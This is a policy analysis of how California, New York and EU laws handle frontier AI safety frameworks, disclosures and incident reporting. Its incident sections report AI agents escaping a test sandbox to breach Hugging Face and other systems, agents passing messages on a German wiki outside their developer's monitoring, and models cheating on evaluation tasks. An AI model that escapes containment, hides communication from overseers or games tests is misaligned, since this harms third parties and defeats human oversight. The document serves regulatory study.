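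The companies had published some explanation for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Readers could not fully identify 252 of these changes (64%) from the explanations. For 118 of the 252, the explanation contained no hint of the change. For the other 134, the company had named the general subject, such as its safeguard requirements, but not the specific change. Readers could not fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

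Zhu also reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The frameworks grew longer too, because the companies added 173 commitments. If those additions are counted as changes, the share falls to 48%.

The numbers are best treated as approximate, because Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes with no hint at all fell from 53% to 30%, although the 64% figure hardly changed (it had been 67%).

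The table gives four of the changes that Zhu traced.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What the developer told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI, June 2026** | Deploy only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | Judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety | Nothing that Zhu could find |
| **Microsoft, February 2026** | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | That it was adjusting the schedule to match regulation |
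| **Meta, 2026** | Do not release a model that reaches the high-risk threshold | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | The change itself |
| **Google DeepMind, 2025** | Treat AI research as a danger when it speeds up progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Same test against "historical rates", with no number | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |

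### Companies that write their own standard

Critics object that such a law rewards vagueness. A company that breaks an ambitious promise in a voluntary framework loses only some credibility. Once the law can punish a broken promise, the company's lawyers have a reason to write "regularly" instead of "every month", and the law sets no minimum standard to prevent this. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It also questions whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk.

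Two of the changes in the table fit the objection well. xAI published its numerical limit two days before SB 53 took effect and replaced it with a general judgement six months later. Microsoft had promised to review its framework twice a year, then moved to once a year, the minimum under both the California law and the EU code. The legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to weaken its promise.

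Overall, however, the share of changes that weakened existing commitments did not rise after SB 53 took effect. Zhu found that it was 78% in revisions completed before 1 January 2026 and 72% in those completed afterwards. DeepMind dropped its number before the law applied. There were only twelve revisions, and companies could prepare for the law in advance, so these figures can't settle whether SB 53 made frameworks vaguer. Nor is there evidence that the duty to justify changes made revisions easier to follow, since the share of changes that readers could not fully identify was 60% before that date and 67% after it.

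A company can also keep two documents, as Anthropic does, and make bolder promises in the voluntary one than in the one written for the law. SB 53 partly guards against this, because its ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. This protection is weaker, though, because a company that sincerely promised something last year and no longer does it has not necessarily lied.

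Defenders of the law reply that a standard fixed by the legislature would soon be out of date. Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", as quoted in a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic praised SB 53 for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures, although a regulated company could be expected to like that. Its own record partly supports the argument. If a company with its expertise had to revise a threshold for automated research twice in one summer, a number that legislators wrote into law in 2025 would probably have been wrong by 2026.

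The same record should worry anyone who relies on the thresholds, because Anthropic was redefining this one as its models approached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the revisions, but an outsider can't tell, and a rule does not constrain the company much if it can rewrite the rule when its models are close to the threshold.

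Legislators could let companies set their own standards and still require them to report changes more fully. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens it. A redline, a copy of the document with all the edits marked, would do most of this automatically. Anthropic already publishes redlines for many of its revisions, though not for the largest one, from version 2.2 to 3.0. In the next revision, the redline marked all five material changes, while the prose explanations missed or obscured two of them. Such a rule would not become outdated, however fast the technology changed, because it concerns only how companies report their edits.

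### METR's assessment and the missing evidence

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic voluntarily let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This went well beyond anything in SB 53. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

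METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

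METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

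A public summary can be accurate and still leave out important information. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two, thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", especially for readers who wanted to know whether the company was near a danger threshold.

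Outside readers can also miss weaknesses in the evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report drew partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The public could not fully check this criticism because the survey questions were in a supplement that Anthropic shared with METR but did not publish. The supplement also contained an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

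SB 53 would not have filled these gaps. It permits redactions for trade secrets, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave, and it requires no public report on models that a company uses only internally, where much of this acceleration takes place. Cal OES might receive a summary, but only if the company had assessed a catastrophic risk from that use, and the public could not request it. Anthropic has a serious argument for secrecy, since publishing its methods could help every rival speed up and so worsen the danger that disclosure was supposed to reveal. But that is a much weaker reason to withhold the methods from officials who can protect confidential material.

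A British House of Commons committee tested this distinction when its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity did not rule out confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a private copy by 11 December.

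## How incident reporting works and how the events of 2026 tested it

A developer chooses when to publish a transparency report, because it chooses when to release the model, but an incident report is due within a fixed period after the developer discovers that something has gone wrong. Incident reports could therefore give officials information that a developer would rather keep to itself. Whether they do depends largely on how each law defines an incident, and the definitions fit the best-known events of 2026 poorly.

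### What counts as an incident

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

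The first three kinds require harm that has already happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, read the second kind as requiring harm on the scale set by SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Oddly, the first kind would not cover a foreign intelligence service copying the weights of a leading model unless the theft led to somebody's injury.

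Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it is narrow because an event has to satisfy every part of it. It excludes a model that deceives a customer rather than its developer, and a model that ignores its controls without deceiving anyone.

New York's amended act, *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident. Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Both laws take effect at the start of 2027.

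New York had considered a much wider definition of a reportable incident. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate would have made large developers report the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use of a frontier model, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm itself did not have to occur. The final law dropped this definition but kept the draft's 72-hour reporting deadline.

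The EU's threshold for a serious incident is lower in some ways. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and so is a violation of rights that injures nobody. But some harm must still have happened, and DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

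### From discovery to the authority

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), it will have 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, whichever comes first. Working out what a model did can take weeks, so a company in California could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until its investigation was over. That argument would be much weaker in New York because a reasonable belief is enough to start the deadline.

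Both states set a shorter deadline, 24 hours, for disclosing an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must disclose it to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. That authority may not be the office that collects ordinary reports.

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure if their model caused it or they reasonably suspect it did, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). For serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, they have 15 days from when they learn of the model's involvement. The deadline for a cybersecurity breach is 5 days, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked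 German wiki*.

A report to either state can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would probably leave unanswered: how hard it was for the model to escape its test environment, whether the instructions or incentives pushed it towards the behaviour, how long the company took to notice and to regain control, and whether earlier incidents had given the company any warning. Without those answers, an official can't tell whether the incident was a one-off or is likely to happen again.

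The EU code requires much more. Signatories must describe the timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, model's role in those events, corrective action and root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

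In California, incident reports go first to Cal OES. The office must review reports from developers, but it may ignore those from members of the public. It may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but it is not required to do so. New York's office will have similar discretion but must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general. It may also share developers' summaries of risk from internal use, which are not on California's list of shareable documents.

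A federal rule could eventually replace part of this system. Both states let their offices accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each report. California's statute has no such clause, so Cal OES could accept a federal standard and stop receiving reports from developers that chose to follow it. This is hypothetical for now because, as Fischer and Presta point out, no federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI system's escape from its developer's control.

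### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, had caused the breach. It said they had left an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

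A developer that learned of a reportable incident on 16 July would have had to report it by 19 July under New York's rule, by 21 July under the EU code's rule for cybersecurity breaches and by 31 July in California. Whether the incident was reportable at all is harder to determine.

Arnold and Llerena tested it against the four kinds that the state laws share. It caused no physical injury and limited financial damage, which ruled out the first three. That left deception of the developer, where they found each part of the definition uncertain:

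- **Deception.** The models tried to pass their developer's test with information they had taken from someone else, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and public accounts do not establish whether they tried to hide it.
- **The evaluation setting.** The incident happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, and apparently not to provoke an attack on a real company. The exemption for evaluations therefore probably does not apply.
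- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest part to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and this event was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

They concluded that the answer was arguably no. California officials said more firmly that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported on 9 September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

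The third test is close to circular. An official would usually need the details of an incident to judge whether it showed increased catastrophic risk, but the developer has to send those details only if it has already decided that the incident did. California's officials could judge this case because Hugging Face had detected the breach and announced it. If the models had broken into a company that didn't notice, only OpenAI would have applied the definition, and the state might never have known about the incident.

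European lawyers read their own law more generously, though they disagree about whether it covers the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta, citing the same article, are more doubtful. They write that the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, since it led to no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

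The dispute probably depends on how much damage to a company's computer systems counts as serious harm to property. There is a reasonable case for counting a breach that compromises working infrastructure, but a much weaker case if a model only explores the systems.

The unreleased model raises a separate problem in Europe. TNW reports that the duties in Article 55 begin once a provider places a model on the market, and that OpenAI named an internal research model as mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If that model was already on the European market, it would be harder to argue that the whole incident fell outside the Act. That argument would be stronger for an incident involving only unreleased models. SB 53 avoids this problem because it defines frontier models by their training compute, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use.

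| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the law require a report?** | No, according to state officials; arguably no, according to Arnold and Llerena | Not yet in force; the same definition would probably give the same answer | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch; unclear, according to Fischer and Presta |
| **Physical injury** | Decisive for two of the four kinds, and nobody was injured | Same | Not essential, since serious harm to property or a violation of rights is enough |
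| **Evaluation setting** | Excludes only deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit | Same | No exclusion in the definition |
| **Unreleased model** | Covered if trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Doubtful, since the duties begin when a model is placed on the market |

Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU's rules were therefore associated with a formal report in this case, while California's were not, though lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act required the report. A company that has signed a code with a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has some reason to report an incident before settling whether it meets the legal definition.

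OpenAI also published a technical report and let outsiders investigate, both voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena warn that firms that cooperate in this way attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet.

### The German wiki and other cases without a clear deadline

In the second European test, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another, TNW reports. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in a way their developer did not intend. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything in public.

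OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that it had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported without undue delay. It is also unclear which obligation OpenAI was meeting. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither the 5-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches nor the 15-day deadline for serious harm clearly applied.

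The wiki might come closer to California's fourth kind of incident than the Hugging Face breach did. Agents that exchange messages on an outside website could be avoiding their developer's monitoring, and OpenAI's monitoring did not catch them. But someone would still have to show that the agents used deception to avoid monitoring and that their behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the state laws' threshold.

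OpenAI did not file a formal report every time. In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew about another incident, known as RubyGems, and was in contact with the company, but had received no official report. Euractiv adds that the law does not make entirely clear how severe an incident has to be before the duty applies. So the same company, under the same rules and within a few months, formally reported two incidents and did not report a third. (The Commission was still questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in late November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.)

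Companies disclosed some other incidents much later than any of these deadlines would have allowed. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Fischer and Presta write that nearly two months had passed by then, and that Google spoke only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

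A 72-hour or even a 15-day deadline would have made a real difference in those two cases if the definition had covered them, which suggests that the definition matters more than the deadline. New York's shorter deadline improves on California's, but it speeds up only the reports that the shared definition requires, and on the evidence of 2026 there may be very few of those.

Every deadline also depends on the developer noticing the incident. The EU code partly addresses this. The Future of Life Institute notes that signatories must watch outside sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other third parties a clear way to report problems. California lets members of the public report directly to the state. These channels suit events like the wiki, which left traces on a public website, but are of little use for an incident that stays inside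 a company's own network.

### Near misses or completed harm

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The state laws cover near misses only through their deception clause, and the AI Act's definition does not clearly cover them.

Aviation shows what can go wrong when companies keep near misses to themselves. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misread an ambiguous chart and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no effective way to warn other airlines' pilots. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The accident helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports of near misses and other hazards from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers since 1976.

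The parallel with AI is reasonably close. Between them, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reported several incidents in 2026 in which models under test reached real systems. Developers run similar evaluations in similar environments, so a flaw that one company finds could well exist at another. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, argues that the EU's rules fall short because they do not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The brief recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

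Officials would often learn less from a report of a disaster that had already happened. If a model contributed to the deaths of more than 50 people, they would usually know about the deaths already, as Arnold and Llerena also point out. The report could still be valuable if the model's role was hidden, as it might be after an unexplained disease outbreak. But it would come too late to prevent that harm and would mainly help prevent the next case.

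Near-miss reports should also stay useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. While models improve quickly, a near miss may be the first sign of an ability that nobody had measured. If progress levelled off but use kept spreading, the same failures would recur at many companies, and officials could compare them to look for common causes. Analysts use aviation reports in much this way, even though the basic technology of airliners changes slowly.

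The main objection to near-miss reporting is the number of reports it could produce. Arnold and Llerena recount METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, developers could send a small office more reports than it could handle. The aviation system handles around 100,000 reports a year, but it has had five decades to build the staff and methods for sorting them.

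A definition could limit the number of reports without requiring that someone be injured first. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report the events most likely to change our understanding of risk. These are events that were unexpected, that showed advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. Thefts of model weights and losses of control would always count. They argue that a broader definition would be manageable because the state reports are so brief, and that lawmakers could keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

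They also expect the right definition to change. Once engineers understand and have dealt with a type of failure, reports of it become less useful, while new types appear. That is a reason to let an agency adjust the definition. New York's office may be able to do this because, according to Morrison Foerster, it can impose additional reporting requirements to further safety and transparency. Cal OES has no comparable power to widen the definition in SB 53.

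### Confidential or public reports

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and the Commission's refusal to give a date for the wiki report suggests that the EU's system will not be very open either. Confidentiality lets a company describe a security weakness without telling attackers about it, and the company is likely to write more frankly if its competitors and customers won't read the report.

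Secrecy also hinders the response to an incident. Arnold and Llerena found that outside experts, including employees of rival developers, were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face breach, and that these experts could help only because the basic facts were public. Companies that run the same vulnerable software need a warning too, and a report kept in a state office doesn't give them one. GovAI notes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, firms that the agents had breached and government evaluators, not through the reporting laws.

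Aviation combines confidential reporting with publication. NASA runs the reporting system. It removes details that could identify the person who filed a report, then publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. It also sends alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

California's nearest equivalent is Cal OES's annual summary, which will give only aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. Aggregated information is much less useful to an engineer than an account of what failed, and a summary can appear up to a year after the incident.

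As of early December 2026, the public record does not show how many incident reports California has received under its law, or whether it has received any. Cal OES's portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how to submit a report but does not give the number received. The state's register of agency reports, in Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the due date of the first summary but no filing.

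The first summary may be hard to interpret. A count of zero could mean that no serious incident occurred, that developers failed to notice or report one, or that the definition excluded everything that did occur. After the events of 2026, the third explanation would be the most plausible. A low count would be poor evidence that frontier AI was safe, although readers could easily take it as proof of safety.

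### Learning or blame

A reporting system can help engineers learn from failures or help officials find and punish the people responsible. These purposes conflict, because someone who expects punishment has a reason not to report.

American aviation largely separates voluntary incident reporting from enforcement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the following year, because people were less likely to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it. Accidents must be reported separately, and an independent board investigates them.

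The AI laws do less to separate collecting reports from enforcement. In California, Cal OES collects reports and the Attorney General enforces the law, but the statute does not prevent officials from using a report against the company that filed it. In New York, one office will receive reports and help oversee compliance. In the EU, the AI Office does both. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is a weaker assurance than immunity from penalties.

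A developer with an ambiguous incident therefore has an incentive not to report it. Reporting may draw attention to a broken promise in the company's safety framework, which is itself a violation of SB 53. If the company stays silent, it risks a penalty only if the incident comes to light and officials decide that it met a very narrow definition. The private summaries of risk from internal use create a similar incentive, because a company that assesses less has less to disclose, so Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments.

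A GovAI brief recommends that governments pilot safe harbours, which would protect companies from some penalties if they reported early and candidly. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to make sure they fix the failures. Without these measures, a safe harbour could let a careless company escape the consequences by filing a report. A sensible safe harbour would exclude deliberate violations and serious harm, as aviation's does.

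Aviation's experience may not transfer fully. Its reports come mostly from individuals, who want to protect their own careers and have less reason to protect their employer's share price. Because there are hundreds of thousands of them, NASA can hide a reporter's identity by removing the name, date and flight number. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an engineer at a rival could often guess which company had filed an anonymous report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals for AI make different and sometimes conflicting design choices, and that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed when each choice is appropriate. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, so there was little practical experience to draw on.

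## Who checks the disclosures and what enforcement has followed

Developers write their own safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports, and they hold most of the evidence about whether these are accurate. If nobody can catch a false report, officials who rely on it may make a worse decision than they would with no report. California's law depends largely on someone reporting a problem, while the EU's regulator can demand evidence and test a model itself.

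### How a false or missing disclosure would come to light

A missing transparency report is the easiest problem to spot, since anyone can see that a company has released a model without one. It is harder to tell whether the law required one, because outsiders rarely know how much computing power a model took to train. A failure to report an incident can go unnoticed indefinitely if the incident left no traces outside the company. A false summary of a risk assessment is harder still to catch, because only the company has the full assessment.

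Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only against large frontier developers. These developers are liable if they fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a prohibited false statement, or break their own frameworks. A nonprofit that finds a breach can publicise it or complain to the state.

Inside information under SB 53 comes mainly from employees. The law prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report potential critical risks to the attorney general, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). This protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken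 the act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

That leaves out many people who might notice a false disclosure, such as an engineer on a product team who knows that a published test result is wrong. The engineer would still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. But that law doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no rule, and this gap could be large because SB 53 lets each company write most of its own rules. Neither provision is written for contractors.

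New York's amended act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but the state's general labour law protects employees and many contractors who report a breach of law or a substantial danger to public safety. From 1 January 2027, the new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' filings, and the attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements. The office can ask for more information through its rules, but at first it will rely on what developers choose to disclose.

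The EU's AI Office has more ways to check. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and to appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

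The AI Office also takes information from outsiders. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies could be useful checkers because they work with a model every day and may notice when it doesn't match its documentation.

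### What a violation can cost

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same ceiling. Some articles give 7% instead of 3%, but that is the Act's ceiling for prohibited practices such as social scoring.

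For a big company, the maximum fine is far larger in Europe than in America. The 3% ceiling exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and reaches €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. California's maximum penalty for one violation would cover about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

A company with several violations could owe several penalties, and it may care more about its reputation or customers than the money. Still, a penalty this small would hardly deter a company that expected to gain much from hiding a problem. It is better at deterring careless breaches, which cost little to prevent.

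| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside information** | Protection for safety staff, plus general whistleblower law | General whistleblower law | Whistleblower tool and complaint channels |
| **Further evidence** | Subpoenas in an investigation | Additional reports under the office's rules | Document requests, model evaluations |
| **Who acts** | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office overseeing developers | Commission, through the AI Office |
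| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcement by early December 2026** | Subpoena and lawsuit, based on older laws | None, since the act is not yet in force | Information requests; no formal proceedings yet |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

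The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

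OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

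SB 53 deserves some credit for this dispute. An outside group compared a company's published promise with its published account of a model and found an apparent mismatch. Before 2026, that would only have embarrassed the company, but under SB 53 it could be a violation. The comparison took little effort because both documents were already public.

Settling the dispute is much harder. A court would have to decide what the framework meant and whether OpenAI's tests justified its conclusion, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence on the second question. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's claim to have complied, but it doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

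The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation, so other companies had no official guidance on whether they could clarify a promise in the same document that announced a model. If they can, a framework constrains them much less, because a company could reinterpret an inconvenient passage on release day without going through the process for changing it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, essentially that a company choose its own plan, follow it and be honest about it.

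### What the AI Office has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55.

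Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Companies can easily answer such questions about their practices in general terms in a published framework, so there was good reason to ask for specifics.

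The EU asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about that summer's incidents, which included the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. California's law does not provide for officials to routinely review what companies volunteer and ask for more when it is inadequate.

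Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had filed formal reports on two incidents by then. Those reports had probably not given the Commission a full account, since it still had to ask how many incidents there had been.

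The Commission has described these exchanges more cautiously than some accounts, which call them an investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So nearly five months after the Hugging Face breach, the EU had neither found a violation nor cleared the companies.

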